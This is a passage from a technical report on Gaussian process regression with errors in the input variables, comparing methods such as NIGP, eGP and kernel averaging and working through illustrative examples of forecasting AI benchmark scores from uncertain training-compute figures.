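Errors in the training inputs are harder to handle, because they affect the fitted curve as well as its use. *Wasserstein-type Gaussian Process Regressions for Input Measurement Uncertainty* (2026) accordingly lists methods that use an input distribution when forecasting separately from those that approximate input noise during training. The best-known training method is McHutchon and Rasmussen's noisy input GP (NIGP). It gives each training point its own extra noise,

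$$d_i = \bar f'(x_i)^2\,\sigma_x^2,$$

and puts these values on the diagonal of a matrix D, which joins the noise term in both predictive equations:

$$\mu(x_*) = m(x_*) + \mathbf{k}_*^{\top}(K+\sigma_n^2 I + D)^{-1}(\mathbf{y}-\mathbf{m}),$$

$$v(x_*) = k(x_*,x_*) - \mathbf{k}_*^{\top}(K+\sigma_n^2 I + D)^{-1}\mathbf{k}_*.$$

The variance rises because the scores are now less informative about the curve, and the mean changes because scores from steep stretches get less weight. In the earlier S-shaped example, the score climbed by 25 points per tenfold step on one stretch and was flat elsewhere. The noise variance would be 60.25 on the steep stretch and 4 on the flat part, so a score from the flat part would get about fifteen times as much weight as one from the steep stretch.

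The difficulty is that the forecaster needs the curve to find the slopes, and the slopes to fit the curve. McHutchon and Rasmussen break the circle by alternating between them:

1. Fit a standard GP and ignore the input errors.
2. Calculate the slope of its predictive mean at each training point.
3. Add the corresponding dᵢ to the noise at each point.
4. Adjust the kernel settings, σₙ² and σₓ² to make the observed scores as probable as possible.
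5. Recalculate the slopes from the new fit and repeat.

Because of step 4, users of NIGP don't need to know the size of the input error. The software can estimate σₓ² because input errors cause scatter where the curve is steep, while output noise causes it everywhere. In the S-shaped example, the flat part gives an output noise variance of 4. Dividing the additional variance of 56.25 on the steep part by the squared slope of 625 gives an input variance of 0.09, which matches the correct input error of 0.3.

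This works only if the slope varies, because the two kinds of noise can't be distinguished on a straight line. With AI data, the estimate of σₓ² also includes differences in training efficiency. If one developer's training methods are twice as efficient as another's, its model performs as though it had twice the compute, which moves the point sideways on the plot exactly as an error in the compute figure would. The distinction between efficiency and measurement error matters for a forecast at an exactly stated amount of compute, because the compute figure has no measurement error but the new model will still differ from others in efficiency.

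The input noise variance is easier to estimate when several outputs share the same inputs. McHutchon and Rasmussen note that it must then be the same for every output, so the software can estimate it from all of them together. A forecaster with scores on ten benchmarks for the same set of models could use all ten to estimate one compute error variance. Benchmarks with steep stretches at different levels of compute would be especially useful. When the input is the previous year's benchmark score and the output is this year's, both contain the same kind of benchmark noise, so the forecaster can set the two noise variances equal.

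McHutchon and Rasmussen designed the method for input noise of constant variance, and suggest keeping that noise no larger than the length scale. Errors in compute figures are unlikely to have constant variance, since a developer's published number is usually more accurate than an outsider's guess. *Development of an uncertainty-aware equation of state for gold* (2025), which models how gold behaves under pressure, handles varying input noise by giving each data point its own input covariance. In the notation here, σₓ² becomes σᵢ². With a slope of 10, a published figure with an error of 0.02 adds 0.04 to the noise variance, and a guess with an error of 0.3 adds 9, so the published figures mostly determine the fit of the same line.

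For a new model whose compute is measured in the same way as that of the training models, McHutchon adds one more term, the squared slope at the forecast point times σₓ². This term should be zero when the forecast is for an exactly stated amount of compute. If the training run may depart from the plan, the term should use the variance of that departure, σ\*², instead of σₓ². The two need not be equal, because σₓ² is the error variance in old compute records.

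### Correcting the variance after a standard fit

Johnson and colleagues wanted a cheaper method for satellite data, where instrument specifications already give the size of the input errors. Their error GP (eGP) trains a standard GP once, keeps its predictive mean, and changes only the variance:

$$v_{\text{eGP}}(x_*) = T_{**} + k(x_*,x_*) - \mathbf{k}_*^{\top}(K+\sigma_n^2 I + T)^{-1}\mathbf{k}_*.$$

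With one input, the added terms are

$$T_{**} = \bar f'(x_*)^2\,\sigma_x^2, \qquad T_{ij} = \bar f'(x_i)\,\sigma_x^2\,\bar f'(x_j).$$

T\*\* is the delta-method variance for the forecast input. The matrix T accounts for errors in the training inputs and reduces how much variance the data can remove. With several inputs, such as compute and release date, each slope becomes a vector and σₓ² becomes a covariance matrix, which can include correlations between errors in different inputs of the same model. An interval for a measured score must also include σₙ².

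Leaving the mean uncorrected is a compromise, because the mean and the variance then come from different weightings of the data. *GPs and Uncertain Inputs through the Ages* reports that in the developer's experiments the corrected weights were almost the same as the originals, with no real difference in accuracy. This is less certain to hold for an S-shaped curve with few data points, where the weights on steep and flat stretches can differ by a factor of fifteen.

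A more serious risk is counting the same error twice, because a learned noise term already includes most of the scatter due to input errors. In the earlier example with compute spread evenly over four tenfold steps, the learned noise variance of 12.4 was right for a new model with compute measured the same way. Adding T\*\* = 9 raises the variance to 21.4 and widens the 95% interval from ±6.9 points to ±9.1. With plenty of data, the wider interval would cover about 99% of new scores. To avoid double counting, the forecaster can fix σₙ² at the known benchmark noise before applying the correction, or retrain with the correction in place, as NIGP does.

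### Independent and shared errors

NIGP's correction matrix has entries only on its diagonal, and eGP's has entries everywhere. The difference follows from the Taylor expansion. For two training models i and j, the covariance between the output errors is

$$\operatorname{Cov}\left[\varepsilon_i \bar f'(x_i),\; \varepsilon_j \bar f'(x_j)\right] = \bar f'(x_i)\,\operatorname{Cov}(\varepsilon_i,\varepsilon_j)\,\bar f'(x_j).$$

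If the errors are independent, the covariance between the errors of models i and j is zero whenever i and j differ, so only the diagonal of the matrix remains. McHutchon derives this explicitly, and the 2011 paper marks the matrix as diagonal. If every model shares the same error, the covariance is σₓ² for every pair, which gives the full matrix T in the eGP formula.

Johnson and colleagues describe the input noise as white, which normally means the errors are independent, so their assumption seems to require a diagonal matrix. But the printed formula gives the variance for a single error that shifts all the training inputs together. A forecaster who has independent estimates of each model's compute should set the off-diagonal entries to zero.

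Shared errors are plausible in compute records, however. Outside analysts often have to assume what fraction of peak speed the chips reached during training. If they use the same assumption for every model and it is 25% too high, every compute figure is about 0.1 too high on the log scale. Adding more models to the data doesn't reduce this error, as the table below shows for a forecast at exactly 10^27 FLOP. The table uses the five-level line again, with the slope of 10, benchmark noise of 2, compute error of 0.3 and no correction for attenuation.

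| Models at each of the five levels of compute | Standard deviation of the line, independent errors | Standard deviation of the line, one shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 points | 3.7 points |
| 10 | 1.2 points | 3.1 points |
| 100 | 0.4 points | 3.0 points |

The choice of matrix hardly matters with five models, but with 500, the diagonal matrix gives an interval less than a seventh as wide as it should be if the error is shared.

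Real errors are likely to be partly shared. The same expansion covers that case if Cᵢⱼ stands for the covariance between the errors of models i and j:

$$T_{ij} = \bar f'(x_i)\,C_{ij}\,\bar f'(x_j).$$

For example, if half the error variance comes from assumptions shared across a developer's models, Cᵢⱼ is 0.09 on the diagonal, 0.045 for two different models from the same developer, and zero for models from different developers. The forecaster has to supply these covariances, because a few dozen scores are probably too few to estimate them.

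If an analyst estimates the new model's compute with the same faulty assumption, its recorded position shifts by the same amount as all the others. On a straight line, the two shifts cancel. The correct standard deviation of the line in the five-model example is then 2.1 points, the same as for the standard interval. The eGP formula gives 4.7 because it adds the training error and the forecast error as though they were unrelated. Correcting this requires an extra covariance in each entry of **k**\*, equal to the product of the slope at the forecast point, the shared error variance and the slope at the training point.

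### Second-order terms

A tangent is a poor substitute for the curve if the curve bends within the plausible range of the error. Including the next term in the Taylor expansion gives

$$y \approx f(x) - \varepsilon_x f'(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon_x^2 f''(x) + \varepsilon_y.$$

The squared error εₓ² has mean σₓ² and, if the error is Gaussian, variance 2σₓ⁴. It is also uncorrelated with εₓ. For a known curve, the mean and variance of the score are therefore

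$$E(y \mid f) \approx f(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}f''(x)\,\sigma_x^2,$$

$$\operatorname{Var}(y \mid f) \approx \sigma_n^2 + f'(x)^2\sigma_x^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}f''(x)^2\sigma_x^4.$$

The shift in the mean is half the curvature times the input variance. Where a benchmark score is levelling off, the curvature is negative, so the mean shifts down. This happens because the score drops more when true compute is below the recorded figure than it rises when true compute is above it by the same amount.

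Suppose a benchmark score follows a logistic S-curve that rises from 5% to 95% over two tenfold increases in compute and reaches 79% at the recorded compute. With an input error of 0.3, the first-order correction gives an average score of 79% and a standard deviation of 14.7 points, leaving out benchmark noise. The second-order correction lowers the average by 3.8 points and raises the standard deviation to 15.7. Exact averaging over the curve lowers the average by 3.1 points and gives a standard deviation of 14.8. The second-order term therefore improves the average but here makes the standard deviation less accurate. Higher-order terms also matter because the input error is large compared with the range over which the curve bends.

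Sato (2025), in *Mitigating the Impact of Location Uncertainty on Radio Map-Based Predictive Rate Selection*, applied this expansion to maps of radio signal strength made by devices whose locations are uncertain. The method starts from NIGP and adds ½f̄″(xᵢ)²σₓ⁴ to each diagonal entry. Sato also derives the shift in the mean but leaves it out of the final formula for the predictive mean, so only the weights on the observations change. To include the shift, a forecaster would have to subtract ½f̄″(xᵢ)σₓ² from each training score before fitting the curve.

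An older method does the reverse, keeping the shift and dropping the extra variance. Girard and Murray-Smith expanded the curve to second order in 2003 and, by McHutchon's account, then averaged over the input error before fitting. The first-order term disappears at that step, because its average is zero. What remains is f(x) + ½σₓ²f″(x), which is again a GP, with the kernel

$$k + \sigma_x^2\,k'' + \tfrac{1}{4}\sigma_x^4\,k''''.$$

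Here the primes are derivatives with respect to the distance between two inputs. McHutchon could find no justification for averaging so early, except perhaps to save computation. Averaging early leaves out the scatter that comes from the slope. For a curve with a standard deviation of 20 points and a length scale of one tenfold step, an input error of 0.3 lowers the prior variance from 400 to 366. The lost variance should reappear as noise in individual scores, but this happens only if the software is allowed to increase the noise term.

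Qureshi, Ogri and colleagues (2025), in *A Taylor Series Approach to Correction of Input Errors in Gaussian Process*, also use second-order terms, but for errors whose direction and size have become known. Their example is a robot that takes measurements and later works out where it really was. If δᵢ is the change needed in training input i, the corrected prediction is roughly

$$\mu_{\text{new}}(x_*) \approx \mu(x_*) + \sum_i \frac{\partial \mu(x_*)}{\partial x_i}\,\delta_i + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \frac{\partial^2 \mu(x_*)}{\partial x_i^2}\,\delta_i^2,$$

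with a similar formula for the variance. These derivatives measure how the forecast responds when a training point moves, whereas NIGP uses the slope of the curve itself. The method would suit a forecaster who learns a model's true compute after fitting the curve. In the earlier case where the largest model's recorded compute was 0.3 too high, it would remove most of the resulting error in the forecast. It can't allow for errors that remain unknown.

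### Computing cost and prior knowledge

Much of this literature is concerned with how much computation the methods require. McHutchon and Rasmussen estimate that the computation for NIGP's correction grows with the square of the number of input variables, D, and that a second-order version would grow with D³. McHutchon estimates that the computation for Girard and Murray-Smith's method could grow with D⁵, because training it requires fifth derivatives of the kernel. eGP's developer doubted that NIGP's repeated fits and restarts would be practical beyond about 2,000 data points, and trained eGP on 5,000 points with 50 inputs.

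Capability forecasts have perhaps a few dozen models and one or two inputs, so any of these methods would run quickly. In practice, the methods differ more in what the forecaster needs to know beforehand. The table below compares the main versions for the five-model line at 10^27 FLOP. Each method uses the correct values of σₙ² and σₓ², and the NIGP and eGP results leave out the uncertainty in the slope.

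| Method | Errors it allows for | What the forecaster must know | Standard deviation of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GP | None | Nothing about input errors | 2.1 points |
| Girard and colleagues | Forecast input | Error variance of the forecast input | 3.7 points |
| NIGP, exact forecast input | Training inputs, independent | Error variance, unless the slope varies enough to estimate it | 3.8 points |
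| NIGP, measured forecast input | Training and forecast inputs, all independent | The same | 4.8 points |
| eGP as printed | One shared training error and a separate forecast error | Error variance | 4.7 points |

The last two rows are close only because there are five models. With ten models at each level of compute, NIGP's figure falls to 3.2 points and eGP's to 4.3.

The derivative approach also works for predicting categories instead of numerical scores. *Multi-class Gaussian Process Classification with Noisy Inputs* (Villacampa-Calvo, Zaldívar and colleagues, 2020) applies NIGP's first-order step to GP classifiers, with software calculating the slopes automatically. The user can supply the input noise if it is known or let the software estimate it. A forecaster could use the same idea to predict whether a model passes or fails each task in a benchmark.

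When the trend in log compute is nearly straight, the forecaster cannot estimate the size of the errors in the compute figures from the scores, and needs outside evidence of how large and how correlated those errors are. Averaging the kernel over the possible errors is an alternative to expanding the curve, but the version that Rahman and Taskin study also requires a known error distribution.

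## Theory: what the correction misses beyond the data, with a worked forecast

A derivative-based correction widens the forecast interval to allow for measurement errors in compute, but it may leave the forecast almost unchanged. If those errors have flattened the trend, the wider interval is still centred on the wrong value. The example below uses made-up figures to show how much this matters for a forecast well beyond the data.

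### Eight models and a forecast at 10^28 FLOP

Suppose a forecaster has capability scores for eight models, whose recorded log compute runs from 23 to 26.5 in steps of 0.5. The true slope is 10 points per tenfold increase in compute, and benchmark noise has a standard deviation of 2 points. The forecaster wants the value of the trend, without benchmark noise, at a log compute of exactly 28. The GP has a linear trend with a vague prior, so it is equivalent to an ordinary straight-line fit. The forecaster fixes the noise term at 2 points, perhaps after running the same benchmark several times.

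If the compute figures are exact, the variance of the forecast is

$$4\left(\frac{1}{8} + \frac{3.25^2}{10.5}\right) = 4.52.$$

Here 3.25 is the distance from the average input, 24.75, to the forecast point, and 10.5 is the sum of the squared distances of the eight inputs from their average. The standard deviation is 2.1 points, so the 95% interval extends 4.2 points on either side of the forecast.

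If each recorded figure has an independent error with standard deviation 0.3, about a factor of two in raw compute, the delta method adds 10² × 0.3² = 9 to the noise variance at every training point, raising it from 4 to 13. The forecast variance becomes 14.7 and the standard deviation 3.8 points, so the corrected interval extends 7.5 points each way. Nearly 90% of the forecast variance comes from uncertainty about the slope, multiplied by the distance to the forecast point.

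The forecast is a weighted sum of the eight scores, and the newest models have the most influence, as in the earlier five-model example. The model at 26.5 has a weight of 0.67, while the one at 24.5 has a weight of only 0.05.

Learning the noise term from the scores might widen the interval without any correction, but eight models are too few to rely on this. Fitting a line to them leaves six degrees of freedom for estimating the scatter. If the scatter's true standard deviation is 3.5 points, the estimate will fall between about 1.6 and 5.5 points in 95% of datasets.

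These intervals are for a model trained with exactly 10^28 FLOP. If the developer is aiming for that figure but could miss it by 0.3 on the log scale, the uncertainty in the new model's compute adds another 9 to the variance. The standard deviation rises to 4.9 points and the interval extends 9.5 points each way.

### The forecast is still too low

The effect of attenuation depends on the population the eight models came from. Suppose that true log compute in this population has a Gaussian distribution with mean 24.75 and variance 1.41. The recorded figures then have variance 1.41 + 0.09 = 1.5, which is also the sample variance of the eight recorded values. The attenuation factor λ is 1.41/1.5 = 0.94, so the fitted slope averages 9.4 instead of 10. At 28, the forecast is too low by an average of

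$$(1-0.94)\times 10\times 3.25 = 1.95 \text{ points}.$$

The standard interval here is too narrow and its centre is too low, so it contains the true trend value in about 67% of datasets. The corrected interval contains it in 92.5%. The correction fixes most of the undercoverage in this example because the centre's shortfall of two points is small compared with a half-width of 7.5.

Larger compute errors or larger datasets make the shortfall more serious. In the table below, only the size of the errors changes, while the recorded figures and their population variance stay the same.

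| Compute error (log10 units) | Average shortfall at 28 | Half-width of corrected interval | Coverage, standard interval | Coverage, corrected interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 points | 4.7 points | 92% | 95% |
| 0.2 | 0.9 points | 5.9 points | 82% | 94% |
| 0.3 | 1.9 points | 7.5 points | 67% | 93% |
| 0.5 | 5.4 points | 11.2 points | 37% | 86% |

The shortfall grows with the square of the compute error, faster than the interval widens. With an error of 0.5, a factor of about three in raw compute, the corrected interval is very wide but still misses the true value nearly three times as often as it should. In almost all of these misses, the true value is above the interval.

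More data also reduces coverage, which makes attenuation a greater concern. With errors of 0.3 and ten models at each recorded level instead of one (80 models instead of eight), the corrected interval shrinks to 2.4 points either side, but the shortfall stays at 1.95 points. Coverage falls from 92.5% to 64% for the corrected interval and from 67% to 29% for the standard one.

The coverage figures for the corrected interval are also slightly too high, because the correction uses the true slope of 10. A real forecaster has only the fitted slope. If that slope is 9.4, the correction adds 8 to the noise variance instead of 9, and coverage for the eight models drops to about 91%.

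### Why the correction assumes Berkson error

McHutchon and Rasmussen begin with classical error. To use the delta method, they need the curve's height and slope at the true input, which they don't know, so they use the recorded input instead. Villacampa-Calvo and colleagues do the same in their method for classification.

After the substitution, the method assumes that models with recorded compute x score f(x) on average. This would be true if their true compute values were centred on x, which is the Berkson case. With classical error and Gaussian inputs, a recorded figure above the population average μ is too high on average, and the expected error is

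$$E(\varepsilon_x \mid x) = (1-\lambda)(x-\mu).$$

The average score, to first order, is therefore

$$E(y \mid x) \approx f(x) - f'(x)\,(1-\lambda)(x-\mu).$$

The correction omits the second term. In the eight-model example, a recorded figure of 26.5 is too high by 0.06 × 1.75 = 0.105 on average, so the average score there is about one point below the true line. At 23, it is about one point above. These differences flatten the fitted line. The correction adds the same variance to all eight points, which leaves their relative weights unchanged, so the corrected GP fits exactly the same line as the standard one.

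Classical and Berkson errors both increase the scatter around the line. *Bayesian analysis of measurement error models using INLA* (2013) notes that Berkson error biases the estimated residual precision in the same direction as classical error, although its effect on the regression is otherwise very different. The correction accounts for this added scatter but not for the flatter slope that only classical error causes. If the errors of 0.3 in the eight-model example were Berkson errors, the fitted slope would average 10, and the corrected interval would have exactly 95% coverage. The standard interval would still have only 72%.

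Cervone and Pillai argue that a GP with errors in its inputs is neither a classical nor a Berkson problem in the usual sense, because the difference between the curve at the true input and at the recorded one is usually correlated across inputs. But that correlation comes from bends in the curve and disappears on a straight line with independent errors. The labels therefore fit the eight-model example. When the curve bends, they still describe whether the errors are independent of the true inputs or of the recorded ones.

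One remedy for the flattened slope is to turn classical error into Berkson error before applying the correction. Stram and colleagues describe regression substitution, which replaces each recorded input with the expected true input given that record. In the eight-model example, a recorded input x is replaced with 24.75 + 0.94(x − 24.75), so 26.5 becomes 26.395 and 23 becomes 23.105. A line fitted to the substituted inputs has the correct slope on average. The true inputs scatter around the substituted ones with variance 0.94 × 0.09 = 0.085, and the delta method gives the right amount of extra noise. The interval extends 7.8 points either side of the forecast, only slightly more than before, and its coverage is 95%.

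This is easy only because the example specifies the population and the error variance. Zhou, Pati and colleagues (2019), in *Gaussian Processes with Errors in Variables*, study GPs with classical error when both the curve's shape and the distribution of the true inputs are unknown. They correct the bias by estimating that distribution together with the curve, and report that assuming a simple parametric form for the distribution did not work in their simulations. They also note that with Gaussian input errors of fixed size and only one measurement of each input, even the best possible estimate improves at only a logarithmic rate as data accumulate. Forecasters who assume a straight line have a much easier problem, but they still need outside evidence for λ.

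### An error shared by the two newest models

Suppose the true log compute of the eight models runs from 23 to 26.5 and every score lies exactly on the true line, without noise. The only mistake is that analysts overstate the log compute of the two newest models by 0.5, recording 26.5 and 27 instead of 26 and 26.5. The fitted slope falls to 8.6, and the forecast at 28 is 5.5 points too low. Such a mistake is plausible. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news article, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on X that people often overestimate the compute used to train the company's models.

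If analysts had overstated all eight figures by 0.5, the forecast would have been only 5 points too low, because the whole line would have shifted sideways and kept its slope. Overstating the compute of only the two newest models also flattens the line. Understating it by 0.5 steepens the line and makes the forecast 6.1 points too high.

The largest distance between a score and the fitted line is 2.1 points, about the same as the benchmark noise in the original example, so a forecaster would have no reason to suspect the compute figures from these residuals. With benchmark noise of 2 points added to the scores, the standard interval would contain the true trend value only 15% of the time. A correction for independent errors of 0.3 would raise this to 70%.

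A forecaster who suspects a shared error but doesn't know its direction can include it in the covariance matrix. Suppose the forecaster allows for independent errors of 0.3 in all eight figures and a shared error with a standard deviation of 0.5 in the newest two. The shared error adds 10² × 0.5² = 25 to the variance of each of those two scores and the same amount to the covariance between them. The GP then gives less weight to the newest models, and the shortfall drops from 5.5 points to 2.8, while the forecast's standard deviation rises from 3.3 points to 5.1. This improves the forecast, but the forecaster has to guess which models share an error.

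If the direction and size of the error later become known, the forecaster can correct the scores. *Input Bias Correction in Gaussian Process Regression* (Qureshi, Ogri and colleagues, 2026) does this by multiplying the estimated shift in each input by the slope and subtracting the result from the output. In the eight-model case, the true inputs are 0.5 below the recorded ones, so the method adds 4.3 points to each of the two newest scores. This reduces the forecast's shortfall to 0.7 points, which remain because the method uses the flattened slope of 8.6 instead of the true slope.

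Qureshi and colleagues tested the method on a sine curve with 20 training points, whose recorded inputs had a bias of up to 0.5 as well as random noise. Intervals from the standard GP contained the true curve at 81% of test points, and NIGP raised this to only 83%. Correcting the outputs for the estimated bias raised it to 97%. They conclude that correcting only the variance is not enough when the inputs are biased. Their test points lay within the range of the true training inputs. In an extrapolation, a bias that changes across the data can cause larger errors because it changes the slope.

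### Curvature near a benchmark's ceiling

The eight-model example uses a capability index with a straight trend. A percentage score levels off near 100%, so the delta method can give an interval of the wrong shape.

Suppose a benchmark score follows a logistic curve in log10 compute, rising from 5% to 95% over two tenfold increases in compute and passing 50% at a log10 compute of 27.5. At 28, the score is 81% and the slope is 45 points per tenfold increase. If the curve is known exactly but the future model's log10 compute has a standard deviation of 0.3, the delta method gives the score a standard deviation of 13.4 points and a 95% interval from 55% to 108%.

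The upper end of the delta-method interval is an impossible score, and the lower end is too high. Compute has a 95% probability of being between 27.41 and 28.59, and the scores at those two points are 44% and 96%. The delta-method interval has 92.5% coverage, and every miss is a score below 55%. Coverage alone makes the interval look better than it is, because an unexpectedly low score is much more likely than the interval implies, and a large part of the interval's upper half consists of impossible scores.

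The forecaster can avoid this by transforming the scores to log-odds, the logarithm of the proportion correct divided by the proportion wrong. This turns a logistic curve into a straight line, for which the delta method is exact. The interval runs from 44% to 96% when converted back to percentages. The method depends on knowing the ceiling, which may be below 100% if there are errors in the benchmark's answer key.

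Another option is to keep more terms in the Taylor expansion. *System Identification through Online Sparse Gaussian Process Regression with Input Noise* (2016) describes a method that keeps the second derivative of the curve and ignores only higher powers of the input error variance. The paper reports better results than NIGP and attributes them to an extra term in the method's update. It adds that if the input errors are too large for even this approximation, any form of GP regression is likely to fail.

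Extra terms don't help if the curve bends only beyond the data. Suppose the eight models all lie on the straight middle part of the curve, with an average score of 70% and a slope of 10 points. The linear trend predicts 102.5% at 28. Its second derivative is zero everywhere, so a second-order correction is the same as a first-order one and doesn't prevent the impossible forecast.

Estimating a bend from the data is also risky. *A generalisation of the method of regression calibration* reports simulations of a curved relationship between radiation dose and disease. Every method tested had coverage near 95% for the linear coefficient, but coverage for the quadratic coefficient, which describes the curvature, was generally too low with no adjustment and with ordinary regression calibration, especially when Berkson errors were large. Most methods also overestimated the curvature.

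A small mistake in the curvature can greatly change an extrapolation. In the eight-model example, adding 0.5 to the quadratic coefficient and refitting the intercept changes the curve by less than one point everywhere between 23 and 26.5, but changes the forecast at 28 by 4.6 points. On a straight line, the first-order correction handles Berkson error better than other kinds, but the extrapolation may still be unreliable when the forecaster also has to estimate curvature.

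### Uncertainty in the slope

The simplest correction treats the slope as known when it multiplies the slope by the error in the future model's compute. This leaves out a variance of σ\*² Var(β̂), where σ\* is the error in the future compute figure and β̂ is the fitted slope. For a linear trend, however, the standard formula already includes the much larger effect of an uncertain slope over the distance to the forecast point. The ratio between the two is

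$$\frac{\sigma_*^2\operatorname{Var}(\hat\beta)}{(x_*-\bar x)^2\operatorname{Var}(\hat\beta)} = \left(\frac{\sigma_*}{x_*-\bar x}\right)^2.$$

With an error of 0.3 and a distance of 3.25, the ratio is less than 1%. Including the missing term raises the standard deviation only from 4.87 to 4.88 points. The ratio doesn't depend on how precisely the data determine the slope, so the missing term would remain relatively small even if the slope were much more uncertain. For linear extrapolation, a forecaster can usually ignore the missing term and concentrate on attenuation and shared errors.

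### When the correction vanishes

A squared-exponential kernel without a trend causes the opposite problem. Far from the data, the correction is almost zero, not because compute errors are harmless but because the GP's mean has returned to a constant. For this kernel, the slope of the predictive mean is

$$\mu'(x_*) = \frac{1}{\ell^2}\sum_i \alpha_i\,k(x_i,x_*)\,(x_i-x_*),$$

where the αᵢ are weights that depend on the scores and the training inputs. Every term contains the kernel value k(xᵢ, x\*), which falls towards zero much faster than the distance grows.

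This forecast uses the same eight models, with recorded compute from 23 to 26.5 and scores exactly on the true line. The prior mean is their average score, the prior standard deviation is 20 points, the length scale is 0.5 and the noise term is 2 points. The forecast point at 28 is therefore three length scales beyond the newest model. The last column of the table below allows for an error of 0.3 in the future model's compute by adding the squared slope times the error variance.

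| Forecast at | True trend value, relative to average score | GP mean, relative to average score | Slope of GP mean, per tenfold step | Standard deviation | Standard deviation with slope correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 22.5 | 10.7 | −20.8 | 14.4 | 15.7 |
| 27.5 | 27.5 | 2.4 | −9.7 | 19.7 | 19.9 |
| 28 | 32.5 | 0.2 | −1.2 | 20.0 | 20.0 |

At an input of 28, the correction adds 0.13 to a variance of 399.9. With a linear trend, the same error in the future model's compute added 9. The amounts differ because the two forecasting models have very different slopes at the forecast point.

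The correction is larger at 27, but it has little to do with capability there. True capability rises by 10 points per tenfold increase, whereas the GP mean falls by about 21 because it is returning to the prior mean. The delta method squares the slope and so ignores its direction. The correction therefore mostly measures how quickly the GP mean returns to the prior mean beyond the data.

Correcting the training inputs makes almost no difference at 28 either. The eight scores reduce the variance there by only 0.09, from 400 to 399.91. Even if errors in the compute figures made the scores worthless, the variance could rise by only 0.09. Rahman and Taskin prove the corresponding result for a predictor that averages the kernel over the input errors. The predictor's variance approaches the prior variance as those errors grow without limit.

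The forecaster's choice of prior standard deviation determines whether the interval covers the true value. With a prior standard deviation of 20 points, the interval at 28 extends 39 points either side of a mean that is 32 points too low, so it contains the true value. With 15 points, it would extend only 29 points and miss the true value. More accurate compute figures would not change either result.

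A first-order correction that includes the variance of the GP's slope can make this interval too wide. Far from the data, the slope has a mean near zero but a variance of s²/ℓ², which is 1,600 here. Multiplied by the input error variance of 0.09, this adds 144 to the forecast variance and raises the standard deviation from 20 points to 23.3. But the prior variance is 400 at every level of compute, so uncertainty about the future model's compute cannot increase it. A second-order expansion cancels the increase with a term of −144, which comes from the covariance between the curve's height and its second derivative. Leaving out the slope's variance is therefore more accurate here than including it without the second-order term.

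The training correction can have the wrong sign, because it can only increase the GP's variance, whereas a small input error sometimes reduces the uncertainty. Cervone and Pillai proved this for a single known point. For evenly spaced data, Rahman and Taskin show that a small input error reduces the uncertainty at every forecast point one or more steps beyond the data if the inputs are at least about 1.6 length scales apart. Their result assumes known kernel settings and a predictor that averages over the errors correctly. It does not cover the eight models in the example, which are only one length scale apart.

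Adding a linear trend to a squared-exponential kernel restores the correction, because the slope of the trend remains when the rest of the curve fades. It also brings back attenuation, because the forecast again depends on the fitted slope. The forecaster would need to correct the slope as well as the width of the interval.

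## Theory: methods that average over the unknown inputs

Three alternatives to replacing the curve with its tangent are averaging the kernel over the possible input errors, sampling the unknown inputs along with the curve, and adding more error on purpose to measure its effect. Averaging the kernel leaves attenuation in place, while the other two methods can remove it, but only if the forecaster knows roughly how large the compute errors are.

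### Averaging the kernel

Geostatisticians call GP prediction kriging. Cressie and Kornak (2003), in *Spatial Statistics in the Presence of Location Error*, derived kriging equations for data with errors in the recorded locations. Their method, kriging adjusted for location error (KALE), replaces each kernel value with its average over the input errors:

$$K_{ij} = E[k(x_i+U_i,\;x_j+U_j)], \qquad k_{*i} = E[k(x_*,\;x_i+U_i)].$$

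The usual predictive equations then apply. For the squared-exponential kernel and Gaussian errors, averaging over an error of variance q in the distance d between two inputs gives

$$k_q(d) = \frac{s^2}{\sqrt{1+q/\ell^2}}\exp\!\left(-\frac{d^2}{2(\ell^2+q)}\right).$$

For two training models with independent errors, q is 2σ_U², because both inputs contribute an error to the distance. For a training model and an exactly specified forecast point, q is σ_U², because only the training model's input has an error. If all the training models share one error, the distances between them are correct, so their covariances stay the same, but the error still affects their distances from the forecast point.

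Unlike many derivative-based corrections, KALE allows for uncertainty in the slope. In the earlier example with one known model at 10^25 FLOP, the GP's mean peaks at that model, so its slope there is zero. A correction based on that slope leaves the curve's standard deviation there at 4.9 points. With a compute error of 0.3, KALE raises it to 7.4.

As Rahman and Taskin point out, KALE uses only the means and covariances of the scores, so the scores don't have to be Gaussian. No other linear unbiased predictor has a smaller mean squared error. But KALE takes the size of the correction from the prior instead of the data. For a straight-line trend whose slope has prior mean zero, it adds the prior variance of the slope times σ_U² to the noise variance at each training point. With a prior standard deviation of 10 points per tenfold step and an error of 0.3, the added variance is 9, as in the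 delta method. With a prior standard deviation of 30 points it is 81, even if the slope is clearly 10 in the data. In the eight-model example, this would raise the standard deviation at 10^28 FLOP from 3.6 points to 9.2, assuming the line's height at the average input is known. A vague prior on the slope, which is harmless in ordinary regression, therefore makes KALE's interval far too wide.

KALE's prediction errors also have heavier tails than a Gaussian, because their variance depends on the unknown input errors. Cervone and Pillai give a formula for the exact distribution of the prediction errors. Intervals from this formula have the right coverage on average over all possible datasets, but not necessarily for the dataset the forecaster has.

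A plain noise term may be enough when data are plentiful. *Gaussian Processes with Input Location Error and Applications to the Composite Parts Assembly Process* (2020) reports that a GP with a fixed noise term predicts almost as well as KALE when the noise is small and the inputs are close together, but that the difference can be large when the sample is small and the noise is large. A plain noise term may therefore not be enough for a forecast extrapolated from a few dozen models.

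Cervone and Pillai proved that when a Gaussian process has no noise term and ignores input error, adding a data point can increase the prediction error by any amount if its recorded input is close enough to another one. Suppose two models with recorded log10 compute of 25.00 and 25.01 score 70 and 76 because their true values differ by much more than 0.01. The fitted curve has to pass through both scores, so between them it rises at a rate of 600 points per tenfold increase in compute.

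### When a small input error helps

A small input error can make KALE's forecast more accurate than exact inputs would. Beyond one length scale, the squared-exponential kernel curves upwards, so an error that brings a training model closer to the forecast point raises the covariance more than an equal error in the other direction lowers it, and the average covariance rises. Within one length scale, the kernel curves downwards and the average covariance falls. This is why the threshold in Cervone and Pillai's result for a single known model is exactly one length scale.

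With several models, the errors also change the covariances between the training scores. Rahman and Taskin's criterion combines both effects. Let aᵢ be the weight that the standard GP gives to score i, and k″ the second derivative of the kernel with respect to distance. For a small error variance,

$$v_{\text{KALE}}(x_*) \approx v(x_*) - \Lambda\,\sigma_U^2,$$

$$\Lambda = \sum_i a_i\,k''(x_*-x_i) - \sum_{i\neq j} a_i a_j\,k''(x_i-x_j).$$

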